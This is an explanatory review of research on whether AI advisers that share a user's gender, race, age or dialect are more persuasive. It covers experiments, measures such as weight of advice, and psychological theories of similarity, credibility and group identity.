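# Does an AI adviser persuade more when it shares the user's demographic traits?

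## What demographic matching means and how its influence is measured

Demographic matching means giving the source of a message the same gender, race, age or similar trait as the person who receives it. The source is whoever or whatever the message appears to come from, such as a doctor, an actor in an advertisement, or software with a face and a voice. Designers of advisory software have an obvious reason to try matching, because people tend to like those who resemble them and may be more willing to follow advice from someone they like. Psychologists have long documented the tendency to like similar people, called the similarity-attraction effect, though mainly for similarity in attitudes. Whether liking an adviser makes people follow its advice needs separate evidence, especially when the adviser is a machine that belongs to no human group.

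If a virtual assistant explains a home colorectal cancer test to a 58-year-old Black woman in the United States who is overdue for screening, is she more likely to do the test when the assistant looks and sounds like a Black woman of about her age than when it looks and sounds like a young White man saying the same words? Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Voice and Choice*. They asked 317 Black adults aged 45 to 75 which virtual health assistant they would want, found strong support for a Black woman, and used one in their next experiment. But their two experiments compared human and synthetic voices, so all participants in each experiment saw the same assistant, a White man in one and a Black woman in the other. The results therefore don't show whether the assistant people preferred would get more of them screened.

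In a trial reported in *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, 206 college students explained why they had picked a male or a female agent. About 43% mentioned relatability, and one had picked an agent of the same gender "to connect better with the therapist". Another picked a woman because they associated women with nurturing. A student of either gender could have that reason, since it concerns the agent's gender rather than whether it matches the student's.

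### Matching, tailoring and agreement

People often use "personalised" AI to mean three different things, one of which is demographic matching. Matching changes who appears to be speaking but not what they say. In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) changed the speaker in this way. They showed some dental patients a video of a lifelike male avatar reading an aftercare script, and showed others a lifelike female avatar reading the same script.

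Message tailoring changes the words to suit the recipient, regardless of who appears to be speaking. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives a clear example. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) lists the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, and includes instructions to use them in the model's framing, examples and practical advice. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old may get different examples, but the prompt doesn't give the model an age or gender of its own in either case.

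*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested tailoring in financial advice. 240 American investors ranked three anonymised drug companies, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had fixed in advance, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the model knew their age group, gender, ethnicity, job, income and values, and tied its replies to facts of their lives. In a second, crossed manipulation, the model adapted its tone, punctuation and reply length to the personality scores of half of the participants. The AI did not present itself as sharing the participant's demographic traits in either case.

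Opinion agreement means that the source and the recipient hold the same view on the matter they are discussing. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK debate with a language model about topics such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the topic and to behave as an extrovert or an introvert. Participants trusted the model more when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality did not increase trust, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

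In practice, demographic matching occurs together with tailored examples and shared opinions. For example, a chatbot advising a retired teacher might introduce itself as a retired teacher, use teachers' pensions to illustrate its points, and argue, as she does, that shares are too risky. If she follows its advice, nobody can tell which of these features persuaded her. Matching can also create an impression of agreement, since a user who sees a face like her own may assume that the adviser shares her views before it has said anything on the subject. Researchers therefore distinguish actual similarity, which is how alike two parties are on measured traits, from perceived similarity, which is how alike one of them believes they are.

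### The cues a model can carry

Unlike a human adviser, a language model has no gender, age or accent until designers add cues for them, one at a time. This helps experimenters, who can change one cue while keeping everything else the same. But users may not notice a cue, or may find it irritating.

- A stated identity, or persona. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, wanted models to write like a middle-aged African American woman. Raters remarked that most of them came out sounding like a young man, so the identity in a model's instructions need not be the one the user meets.
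- A name. Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, list names with faces and voices among the cues that can set off the sorting into groups that people do with one another.
- A face. Lau and colleagues put a photorealistic AI interviewer, Black or White and male or female, in front of 215 people in a mock job interview. About 95% of them identified its race and sex as intended.
- A voice or accent. Finch and colleagues used a short recording of an African American speaker to give a chatbot that accent.
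- A dialect. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, gave 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang suggestions both in their own variety and in standard American English.
- A conversational style, meaning things like reply length, punctuation and hedging. Style is a demographic cue only so far as people link it with a group, and it can be faint. When Rahman and colleagues adapted it, participants' sense that the AI communicated in their own way rose only from 4.72 to 5.23 on a 7-point scale. Tailoring the arguments raised their sense that the advice drew on their situation from 3.39 to 5.57.

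In some languages, a chatbot's verb forms indicate a gender even if no one planned it. The menstrual health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), for example, referred to itself with "karungi", the feminine form of "I will do".

Different cues for the same group may have opposite effects. Finch and colleagues found that speakers of African American English rated written replies in the dialect below replies in standard English, and rated them lowest where the dialect was strongest. Yet they preferred an African American voice reading standard English to a standard American voice reading it. This contrast is weak evidence, because only 12 people rated the written replies and 8 the spoken ones, all of them university students. The low ratings for dialect may also reflect the quality of the imitation. One participant told Basoah and colleagues that the agent's dialect "sounds like a joke",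 and reactions to a clumsy imitation are poor evidence of how people respond to an adviser they accept as similar.

### What counts as influence

"More persuasive" can refer to at least six outcomes, and studies differ in which of them they record.

| Outcome | What it is | An example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How pleasant the user finds the adviser | Five word pairs such as unfriendly–friendly (Rahman and colleagues) |
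| Trust | Willingness to rely on the adviser | 27 ratings on a 7-point scale (Lau and colleagues) |
| Rated persuasiveness | How convincing the user judges the adviser to be | Ratings on a 5-point scale (Eder and colleagues) |
| Attitude change | The user's opinion afterwards minus the opinion before | Four questions on the topic, before and after (Eder and colleagues) |
| Advice taken | How far a judgement moves towards the recommendation | Share of questions on which the user accepts the model's answer (Basoah and colleagues) |
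| Behaviour | What the user goes on to do | Taking the cancer test |

Researchers report most of these results either as correlations or in standard deviation (SD) units. A correlation, r, shows how closely two measures are related, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.3 means 9%. An effect in SD units, often written d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect of 0.2 would move an average person from the middle of a group to about its 58th percentile.

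The outcomes can give different results because some are users' judgments of the adviser and others are changes in the users themselves. A user who likes the adviser but already agrees with it has no opinion to change. A user may also find a stranger's argument sound without coming to like the stranger.

Eder and colleagues found that rated persuasiveness and attitude change were related to participants' prior opinions in opposite ways. The more participants favoured a proposition beforehand, the more persuasive they rated a model that argued for it (r = 0.27), but the people whose opinions moved furthest towards the model were those who had disagreed with it. Only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move is unlikely to be the main reason. Regression to the mean might be part of it, because people who give an unusually strong answer once tend to give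 a milder one next time even without a conversation, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without one.

The stock-ranking experiment produced a different split. Among participants who heard tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest, but the two groups' ratings of the AI's likeability, trustworthiness and intelligence did not detectably differ. Had Rahman and colleagues measured only liking, they would have found no detectable effect of tailoring. The result also depended on how they measured the decision, since participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest shifted towards the AI's recommendation by almost the same amount with tailoring (27.6 points) as without it (27.4 points).

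An adviser can also seem warmer without becoming more influential. In the study by Basoah and colleagues, Queer slang speakers felt more social presence, a sense of connection with the agent, when it used their slang (d = 0.23), but they did not accept its answers more often. In both dialect groups, satisfaction with an agent correlated with accepting its answers (r = 0.29 to 0.44), but this leaves most of the variation in reliance unexplained.

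Trust is hard to classify because it can be a judgment or an action. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured it both as a rating and as the number of points out of 100 that participants gave the AI in a game with incentives.

An adviser is usually meant to influence behaviour, which is the hardest outcome to observe. Maxim and colleagues and Benadof and colleagues both measure stated intentions but not behaviour. An effect on one intention may not even extend to a related one. *Virtual Health Assistants in Preventive Cancer Care Communication*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 1,363 people in which racial matching affected only the intention to get screened, and only when the assistant was not animated.

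### Weight of advice

When advice comes as a number, researchers can measure how much of it a person takes. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. Then:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user first guesses that a repair will cost 100 dollars, the adviser estimates 140, and the user settles on 120. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the user stayed at 100 and 1 if the user adopted 140. People typically move only about 0.3 of the way toward the advice, even though the average of two independent, honest estimates is usually more accurate than either alone. A matching study would compare the average weight users give to a demographically similar adviser with the average weight they give to a dissimilar one. The score doesn't measure the quality of the advice,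 and it is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is then zero.

Rahman and colleagues adapted the formula to rankings by adding up how many places each stock is out of position. If a participant starts with B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, her ranking is two places away, since A and B are each one place off. If she ends at A, B, C, she has moved the full two places, so her score is 2/2, or 1. The 35 participants who started with the AI's ranking have no score because their starting distance was zero.

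### Matching as an interaction

An adviser and a user match when they share a demographic trait, such as gender. Statisticians call the effect of matching an interaction, because the effect of the adviser's gender depends on the user's gender. The following example shows the arithmetic with made-up attitude shifts, measured in points towards the adviser's position.

| | Male users | Female users |
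|---|---|---|
| Male agent | 12 | 10 |
| Female agent | 6 | 8 |

The matching effect is the average of the two matched cells minus the average of the two mismatched cells: (12 + 8 − 10 − 6) / 2 = 2. The male agent's general advantage is its row average minus the female agent's, 11 − 7 = 4. The male agent persuades both men and women more than the female agent does, and matching adds a smaller effect.

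Smaller designs can give misleading results. Researchers who studied only men would find 12 points with the male agent and 6 with the female agent. They might attribute the whole 6-point difference to similarity, although 4 of those points come from the male agent being more persuasive overall. Researchers who studied only women would find 8 points with the female agent and 10 with the male agent, and would conclude that similarity reduces persuasion. If researchers used only the male agent, they would see 12 points for men and 10 for women, but could not tell whether matching caused the difference or whether men are easier to persuade on that topic. Without a female agent for comparison, they also could not estimate the male agent's advantage.

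In the mock job interviews, Lau and colleagues found an agent effect without a matching effect. Participants rated Black avatars higher than White avatars on cognitive trust, meaning confidence in the interviewer's competence and reliability (5.64 against 5.28 on a 7-point scale). Matching the avatar's race to the participant's made no detectable difference to trust. If Lau and colleagues had recruited only Black participants, they might have reported the same gap as a benefit of similarity.

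The first dental-video experiment by Benadof and colleagues, with 650 participants, used only female speakers, so it could not test matching. The second, with 256, crossed the avatar's gender with the participant's. On a 7-point scale of intention to follow the instructions, men averaged 6.10 after the male avatar and 6.28 after the female one; women averaged 6.69 after the male avatar and 6.37 after the female one. The matching effect is (6.10 + 6.37 − 6.28 − 6.69) / 2 = −0.25, so a match slightly lowered intention. The published interaction of −0.52 is the same contrast before halving, apart from rounding. The interaction's 95% confidence interval runs from −1.01 to −0.03, barely excluding zero, and all four averages are near the top of the scale. The male avatar also wore a jacket and the female avatar a blouse, so the women may have been responding to the jacket rather than to the avatar's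 gender.

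## Theories of why a similar source might persuade

The prediction that a matched adviser will be more persuasive assumes four steps, any of which can fail. The user notices the adviser's trait, takes it as a sign that the two are alike, comes to like or trust the adviser more, and therefore gives its advice more weight.

The user may overlook the trait or misread it, as raters did when they heard a young man in models told to write like a middle-aged woman. If she notices it, she still may not feel similar. About half the adults a woman meets are women, so sharing a gender is weak evidence that two people are alike, whereas sharing a rare illness or a home village would stand out. Visible differences also count against the shared trait, and the largest is that the chatbot is software. Even if she feels similar, she may not like or trust the chatbot, because she resents an imitation of her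 dialect or assumes that someone like her knows no more than she does. Liking the chatbot may not make her more likely to accept what it says, either. The Queer slang speakers who felt more connected to an agent that used their slang did not accept more of its answers.

Even when every link in this chain holds, matching can have a tiny effect on influence. If matching works only through the chain and each relation is linear, the overall effect is the product of the links. Suppose that matching raises perceived similarity by 0.5 SD, each SD of perceived similarity adds 0.4 SD of liking, and each SD of liking adds 0.3 SD of influence. Matching then adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD of influence. These figures are made up, but none of them is unusually low. A two-group experiment would need about 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 100 people per group,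 researchers would probably find a clear effect on perceived similarity but fail to detect the effect on influence.

Liking may produce perceived similarity as well as follow from it. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *You Validate Me, You Like Me, You're Fun, You Expand Me*, point out that people see more similarity between themselves and a partner than may really exist. So if users who feel similar to a chatbot also trust it more, the trust may have come first.

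*Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) describes a long-standing distinction between informational influence, in which people accept what others tell them as evidence about reality, and normative influence, in which they conform to positive expectations. A user who believes that software expects nothing of her has no reason to please it. But the expectations can also be a group's or her own, so a matched adviser might still persuade her by reminding her of what she thinks a woman in her position ought to do.

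### Liking as a reward or as an inference

The American psychologist Donn Byrne, who did much of the early experimental work on similarity and attraction, explained the effect as reinforcement. People want to be sure that they understand the world, but they have few objective ways to check their opinions on politics or religion. Agreement from someone else is therefore rewarding, and the good feeling becomes attached to the person who agreed. Disagreement is unpleasant and has the opposite effect. Byrne put this into a formula:

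liking = m × (rewards / (rewards + punishments)) + k

Here agreements count as rewards and disagreements as punishments, each weighted by its importance, and researchers estimate the constants m and k from data. Someone who agrees with the user on six of eight equally important topics scores 6/8 = 0.75. Someone who agrees on 12 of 16 also scores 0.75, so the user should like both people equally.

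Demographic traits fit this formula poorly because a shared age doesn't confirm any opinion. At most it suggests that the user and adviser will agree, and a few minutes of conversation will show whether they do. An adviser with something new to tell the user also has to disagree with her about something, and on Byrne's account each disagreement makes her like the adviser less. She could still come to like an AI that agrees with her, even if she knows it is an AI, because people can associate pleasant feelings with a machine as they can with a song. But if she suspects that it agrees with everyone, its agreement no longer confirms that she is right.

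According to the rival information-processing account, people like similar strangers because of what they infer from the similarity. Most people think well of their own attitudes and traits, so when they learn that a stranger shares some of them, they infer that the stranger has other good qualities too. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) pooled 240 laboratory studies to compare the two accounts. The effect of similarity depended on the proportion of attitudes or traits shared, how central the attitudes were and how salient the information was. Montoya and Horton concluded that the results largely fitted the information-processing account. However, the dependence on proportion is weak evidence against Byrne's account, because proportion is the main variable in Byrne's formula.

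The two accounts lead to different predictions about an AI that discloses that it is an AI. If a human adviser mentions being a retired teacher, another retired teacher can infer that the adviser has lived on a teacher's pension and has probably faced the same decisions. She can't infer any of this from a chatbot that makes the same statement because a developer typed it into the instructions. So on the information-processing account, disclosure should remove most of the benefit of a matched persona. On the reinforcement account, it should reduce the benefit less, provided that the conversation remains pleasant and the AI mostly agrees with the user.

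Sprecher and colleagues tested four more specific reasons why people might like those who resemble them. A similar person may confirm their views, seem likely to like them back, be enjoyable company, or offer them new resources and perspectives, which psychologists call self-expansion. The researchers asked 620 people, mostly students, to rate a romantic partner or friend on each of these and on similarity in attitudes, interests, social style and background. The four reasons correlated about equally with liking (r = 0.42 to 0.45) and together accounted for 31% of the variation in liking. In a statistical model that included all four, the expectation of being liked had the largest weight (0.27) and self-expansion the smallest (0.13).

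If the same reasons apply to software, the most important one, expecting to be liked, is lost for a user who thinks software can't like anyone. Enjoyment can still apply, and perhaps confirmation can too. But the participants had already chosen these partners and friends, and they answered every question in one sitting, so the figures can't show that similarity caused any of the liking.

### Credibility and status

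Theories of source credibility explain a source's influence more directly than liking does, since liking someone is not obviously a reason to believe them. These theories hold that people accept a message when they think the source knows the truth (expertise) and is willing to tell it (trustworthiness). Hovland and Weiss (1951) observed that many earlier researchers had asked people whether they agreed with statements attributed to various individuals, and had found more agreement when the individual was prestigious. They noted that few had given the same communication to different audiences under different communicators' names and then measured opinions without mentioning the communicator's position. This second procedure is closer to real persuasion, and matching experiments follow the same logic.

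A shared trait should raise credibility only if it bears on expertise or trustworthiness. A woman who has had a hysterectomy can tell another woman what recovery feels like, and a fellow tenant has no obvious motive to take the landlord's side. An AI with a woman's voice or a tenant persona lacks that experience or shared interest. Users who know this have more reason to judge it by its record of accuracy than by its persona. If the persona does make them like the AI more, it should be more likely to raise their ratings of its trustworthiness than of its competence, because liking a communicator can affect perceived trustworthiness but doesn't seem to affect perceived competence.

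People also expect more competence from some groups than from others, regardless of whether they belong to those groups themselves. Sociologists call the traits that carry these expectations status characteristics, and in human groups they influence who gets listened to. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people bring expectations about gender and status to artificial agents as well. Such expectations would give one agent an advantage with all users, like the male agent's general advantage in the made-up example of attitude shifts. They could also make a matched agent less persuasive, if members of a lower-status group defer to a higher-status voice.

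*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* also distinguishes the category people put an agent in from their impressions of its warmth and competence. It describes a 2024 experiment in which people played a social dilemma, a game where individual and collective interests conflict, with software agents that learn by trial and error. Perceived warmth and competence predicted which agents people preferred, even after accounting for how well the agents performed. A persona that makes an adviser seem warmer could therefore make it more appealing, whether or not the persona shares the user's demographic traits.

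### How hard the recipient thinks

Dual-process theories start from the fact that people examine some messages closely and others barely at all. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to think about an issue weigh the arguments, while others rely on simple cues such as the source's attractiveness. Shelly Chaiken similarly distinguished systematic processing from heuristic processing, which relies on rules of thumb.

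In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) tested the idea on 207 students who expected to return for a second session to discuss an assigned topic. They read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. For some students this was their assigned topic, so they had a reason to read carefully. The administrator gave either two or six arguments, and described undergraduates as either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature.

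Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. The other students moved more towards the likable administrator, regardless of the number of arguments. In a second experiment, students who cared little about the issue moved more after one argument from a likable source than after five from an unlikable one, while those who cared more moved slightly further after the five arguments. Chaiken also measured opinions again by telephone about ten days after the first experiment, and found support for the prediction that changes based on a message's content last longer than changes based on its source.

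Chaiken suggested that the less involved students were following the rule that "people generally agree with people they like", which may rest on experience that liking and similarity go together. This would connect similarity to influence, but the experiments didn't test that connection. They varied whether the administrator praised or insulted the students, not how similar he was to them.

The theory implies that an AI adviser's matched face or voice should matter most when the user has little at stake, and that its effect should fade within days. But such cues may also sway people on medical and legal questions, which they care about, if they can't evaluate the arguments. Someone worried about mixing two drugs may have good reason to think hard about the advice but lack the knowledge to judge it, and may fall back on whether the adviser seems trustworthy.

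Similarity might also change how hard people think about a message, instead of replacing thought. *An inquiry into cognitive and motivational mechanisms* describes a view that people process a message more carefully when it comes from a member of their own group, partly because they expect it to be easier to follow. Careful readers are better at telling good arguments from bad ones, so similarity would make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Suppose a strong message shifts opinion by 10 points from a dissimilar source and 14 from a similar one, while a weak message shifts it by 6 points from a dissimilar source and 2 from a similar one. Each source would then average 8 points, and a researcher who ignored argument quality would conclude that similarity has no effect.

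### Facts and values

George Goethals and Eric Nelson argued in 1973 that the usefulness of a similar person's opinion depends on whether the question is one of value or fact. It makes sense to consult someone with similar tastes on a question of value, such as which of two people is more likeable, but agreement from someone different can be more reassuring on a question of fact. Their experiment supported this distinction.

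*The effects of agreement, similarity, kind of information and amount of information* (Gentry, 1975) sets out the reasoning behind the claim about facts, which Goethals had developed a year earlier. A person who holds a belief wants to know whether it reflects the world or their own bias. Agreement from a dissimilar person is better evidence that the belief is true, because that person probably doesn't share the bias, while a similar person may share it and agree for that reason.

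An adviser's agreement is stronger evidence that the user is right when the two make independent errors. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the adviser makes exactly the same errors as the user, they always agree, and the chance stays at 70%.

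This reasoning covers only agreement, but an adviser has to disagree with someone to change their mind. Gentry expected disagreement to reduce a person's confidence more when it came from someone similar. People can easily dismiss a stranger who sees the world differently, but they find it harder to explain why someone with the same outlook reached another conclusion. So even on factual questions, a similar adviser who disagrees could do more to weaken a user's confidence in their first answer, while a dissimilar adviser who agrees would do more to strengthen it.

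Two later experiments did not support the prediction. Gentry asked 160 women to judge two fictional college applicants, then told each woman that another participant, who was similar or dissimilar in how she judged people, had agreed or disagreed with her. Agreement raised confidence, but similarity did not have the predicted effect. In *Social comparison of opinions (1984)*, 180 American students formed an opinion on a question of fact or value, then learned the opinion of another student with similar or dissimilar attitudes. Attitude similarity had no detectable effect on either kind of question. Disagreement lowered confidence on factual questions but not on value questions. Participants also became more confident when a student with a higher intelligence test score agreed with them, and less confident when such a student disagreed. Neither experiment varied demographic similarity, so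 they test the general reasoning but not whether it applies to matched gender or race.

A disclosed AI is an odd case for this theory because it differs from the user in almost every respect. Its agreement on a factual question might feel like an independent check, and giving it the user's age and background could weaken that impression. On values, it starts at a disadvantage. *Social Comparison* divides the evaluation of opinions into three questions: "Do I like X?", "Is X correct?" and "Will I like X?" For someone deciding whether to retire to a particular town, the relevant question is the third, and a similar person who already lives there would be a better guide than an AI, which has never lived anywhere. However, people comparing opinions also consider whether the other party has agreed with their past judgments, and an AI could have such a record without sharing any of the user's demographic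 traits.

### Influence through shared membership

Henri Tajfel and John Turner began with groups, whereas all the theories so far treat similarity as a relation between two individuals. Tajfel defined social identity as a person's knowledge of belonging to certain groups, together with the emotional significance and value of that membership (quoted in Hogg and Reid, *Social Identity and Group Norms*, 2006). The groups can be almost meaningless. In experiments that Tajfel published in 1970, schoolboys believed that researchers had sorted them by how they estimated numbers of dots. They gave more money to members of their own group, though they knew the recipients only by code number and group, and gained nothing themselves. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), which studies bias in AI agents, concludes from this work that even an arbitrary distinction can trigger discrimination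 immediately.

Turner's self-categorisation theory extends this to persuasion. People belong to many groups, and the situation determines which one they have in mind. A woman of 60 may think of herself as a nurse at work and as a Catholic at a funeral. When she thinks of herself as a member of a group, she sees herself and the other members as interchangeable, and she expects to agree with them on matters that concern the group. Their agreement makes her confident that she is right, while their disagreement makes her uncertain. She can resolve the uncertainty by changing her mind or by deciding that the others don't really belong.

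On this theory, shared membership produces influence directly and liking is a by-product, so the nurse may follow the advice of a union representative she can't stand. Shared membership can sway careful readers as well as inattentive ones, because a careful reader also has reason to treat her own group's views as evidence about the world. Turner and Goethals make opposite predictions here, since Turner holds that agreement within the group creates confidence even if the whole group is wrong, while Goethals sees the risk that the whole group is wrong as the reason to prefer an outsider's agreement.

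The theory also implies that most demographic matches should not affect persuasion. Wyer (2010), in *Selective Self-Categorization*, predicted that people would find their own group more persuasive only when the trait that defines the group is relevant to the issue. A matched adviser could have an advantage with the Black woman deciding about a cancer test if she thinks of the disease as something that affects Black women in particular, but it should have no advantage when she wants to reset her router.

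### When the adviser has no group

Taken strictly, self-categorisation theory predicts that demographic matching will not make an AI adviser more persuasive once the user knows it is an AI, and may make it less so. The theory attributes the effect of similarity to shared group membership, which a Black woman does not have with a language model that she knows has only been given a Black woman's face and voice. The conversation may also make her think in terms of people and machines, which puts the AI outside her group whatever it looks like. She may even take the persona as a false claim to belong.

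People may respond to a similar adviser without thinking about it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the computers-as-social-actors account, which holds that people apply social rules to machines that show human cues, even when they know they are dealing with machines. On this account, a voice or a conversational turn is enough to trigger habits that people learned with other people, though they may sincerely deny that they would treat a computer this way. Lau and colleagues review related work by Seaborn, in which humanlike cues can trigger social categorisation, but the effect depends on the situation and can shift during an interaction. They also cite a finding that users placed more trust in agents that were both humanoid and members of the user's own group.

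On this account, any social rule might carry over to machines, but only if it already affects how people respond to one another. If sharing the user's race makes a human adviser little more persuasive, it will do little for a chatbot too. And if people respond automatically because they aren't thinking, the response should weaken when they have a reason to think about what they are talking to.

Another possibility is that the user feels she shares a group with the people who made the assistant. An assistant that Black physicians designed with local churches has a real connection to a community, and its face may accurately signal that connection. If this explanation is right, information about who made the assistant should change its influence even if it has no face. A matched face from a company with no such connection should help only until the user learns where it came from, and she might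 then trust the company less for having chosen it. Proponents of the computers-as-social-actors account reject this explanation because they think users respond to the machine itself and rarely think about its programmers.

A user might also form a new group with the machine. Tajfel's schoolboys favored their own group on the basis of an arbitrary label, so a shared task or a team name might be enough for a person and a chatbot. This would solve the membership problem, but designers would have no special reason to match race if a team name worked as well. The analogy is also loose, because the boys were dividing money among other boys, who could benefit from it, and giving a teammate money is different from believing what the teammate says.

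These replies predict different results, so experiments can separate them. If users respond automatically, persuasion should depend on the AI's face or voice, regardless of who made it. If they respond to the community behind the AI, persuasion should depend on what they are told about its makers. If a minimal group is enough, any shared label should work. All three explanations are less certain than the one for a user who mistakes the AI for a person, since she can then believe that it belongs to her group.

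### Predictions compared

The table shows how each theory predicts demographic matching will affect the adviser's influence. The last two columns are for users who accept the shared trait as genuine.

| Theory | Disclosed AI | AI that passes for a person | Factual question | Value question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (Byrne) | Little from the trait; more from agreement | A gain until disagreements emerge | Smaller, since users can check facts | Larger, since only other people can confirm a value |
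| Information processing | Little, since a scripted trait reveals little | A gain if the trait implies good qualities | A gain if it implies knowledge | A gain if it implies shared tastes |
| Source credibility | Little; accuracy counts for more | A gain if the trait implies expertise or honesty | A gain if the experience is relevant | A gain if it implies shared interests |
| Dual-process (Petty and Cacioppo; Chaiken) | A brief gain if the cue still works and users think little | A brief gain when users think little | Depends on effort and ability | Depends on effort and ability |
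| Fact–value distinction (Goethals and Nelson) | Little; the AI remains a dissimilar source | Depends on the question | Agreement reassures less; disagreement unsettles more | A gain |
| Self-categorisation (Turner) | None, unless users find a shared group | A gain if the group is salient | A gain if the group is relevant | A gain if the group is relevant |
| Computers as social actors | Similar to a human adviser's | The same as a human adviser's | As between people | As between people |

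## Laboratory and first-meeting studies of similarity and liking

Psychologists have studied liking far more than the other three steps between a shared trait and influence. Most of their evidence on whether people like those who resemble them comes from experiments in which participants judge a fictitious stranger.

### The phantom other

Donn Byrne first used this method in 1961, and psychologists call the invented stranger a phantom other or bogus stranger. Singh (2023) describes the steps in *Validating Cognitive and Emotional Urges in Comprehending One's Surroundings*. Students fill in a survey of their attitudes on controversial subjects such as premarital sex. For each subject, they choose one of six statements ranging from strongly against to strongly in favour. Later, in the laboratory, the experimenter shows them a survey supposedly completed by another student of the same sex,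 whom they expect to meet.

In fact, the experimenter fills in this second survey based on the participant's own answers. To fake an agreement, the experimenter marks a statement one step from the participant's on the same side of the issue, and to fake a disagreement, one three steps away on the other side. A participant who chose statement 2 would see a 1 or a 3 from a similar stranger and a 5 from a dissimilar one. The participant then rates the stranger, and the meeting never takes place. Because participants know nothing else about the stranger and the experimenter controls the answers, a difference in liking can be attributed to the answers. Ratings of real friends and partners don't allow this conclusion.

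The usual measure of liking adds two 7-point ratings, one of how much the participant would like the stranger and one of how much they would enjoy working together, so scores run from 2 to 14. In 1965 Byrne and Nelson combined the ratings of 790 participants and found that liking rose in a straight line with the proportion of attitudes shared:

liking = 5.44 × (proportion of attitudes shared) + 6.62

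This is Byrne's reinforcement formula with numbers in place of m and k. A stranger who shares 75% of the participant's attitudes should score 5.44 × 0.75 + 6.62 = 10.70, and one who shares 25% should score 7.98. The difference of 2.72 points is nearly a quarter of the scale's range.

Byrne and Clore (1966), in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, tested whether the line depended on reading about the stranger on paper. They had 120 students learn a stranger's 12 opinions from a colour film, a tape recording or a written survey. The format made no detectable difference, even though the film added a face and a voice. But the new line, 6.74 × proportion + 5.06, was steeper than the old one. Byrne and Clore thought the shorter gap between the participant's own survey and the stranger's might explain this. The constants therefore depend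 on the procedure, though the line sloped upward both times.

### Does similarity attract, or does dissimilarity repel?

In 1986 Milton Rosenbaum disputed psychologists' view that agreement makes people like each other more. Ah Yun explains his reasoning in *The Effect of Attitude Similarity On Interpersonal Attraction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). According to Rosenbaum, people expect others to agree with them, so agreement doesn't affect how much they like someone. Disagreement is unexpected and unpleasant, so it makes them like the other person less.

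The linear law can't settle the matter. In these experiments every answer is either an agreement or a disagreement, so the proportion of disagreements is 1 minus the proportion of agreements, and the equation can be rewritten:

liking = 12.06 − 5.44 × (proportion of disagreements)

A psychologist who thinks only agreements affect liking would expect the same scores as one who thinks only disagreements do.

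Researchers can test whether similarity increases liking or dissimilarity reduces it by adding participants who learn nothing about the stranger's attitudes. If Rosenbaum is right, these participants should like the unknown stranger as much as a similar one. Byrne accepted that the test needs such a condition, and Ah Yun judged that researchers had not yet run enough good ones. The condition also isn't neutral if, as Rosenbaum himself held, people expect strangers to agree with them, because participants would then already think of the unknown stranger as similar. Byrne, Gerald Clore and George Smeaton replied to Rosenbaum in 1986 that both processes occur, with people first ruling out those who are too dissimilar and then preferring the more similar among those who remain.

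Later reviewers partly agreed with Rosenbaum. Singh and Simons (2010), in *Attitudes and attraction*, concluded that dissimilarity seems to affect liking more than similarity does. They discuss two explanations, that people approach strangers with mild optimism and that they give dissimilar attitudes more weight. Byrne and Nelson's equation is consistent with the first. It predicts a liking score of 9.34 for a stranger who agrees on half of the topics, which is above the scale's midpoint of 8, and the predicted score doesn't fall to 8 until agreement drops to about 25%.

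The dispute over whether similarity increases liking or dissimilarity reduces it also applies to any experiment on matched advisers. If users like a matched chatbot more than a mismatched one, either effect could be the reason. Researchers can tell which only by adding a third version with no apparent age, race or gender. If the mismatch reduced liking, a designer could avoid this by giving the chatbot no demographic persona.

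### What happens when people meet

Montoya, Horton and Kirchner pooled 460 effects from 313 studies in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (2008), the usual reference for the size of the similarity-attraction effect. Actual similarity correlated with liking at r = 0.47 overall, which is large for social psychology. The correlation depended heavily on how much contact people had had with each other.

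| Contact between the two people | Actual similarity and liking (r) |
|---|---|
| None, as with a phantom other | 0.54 |
| A short interaction | 0.19 |
| An existing relationship | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |

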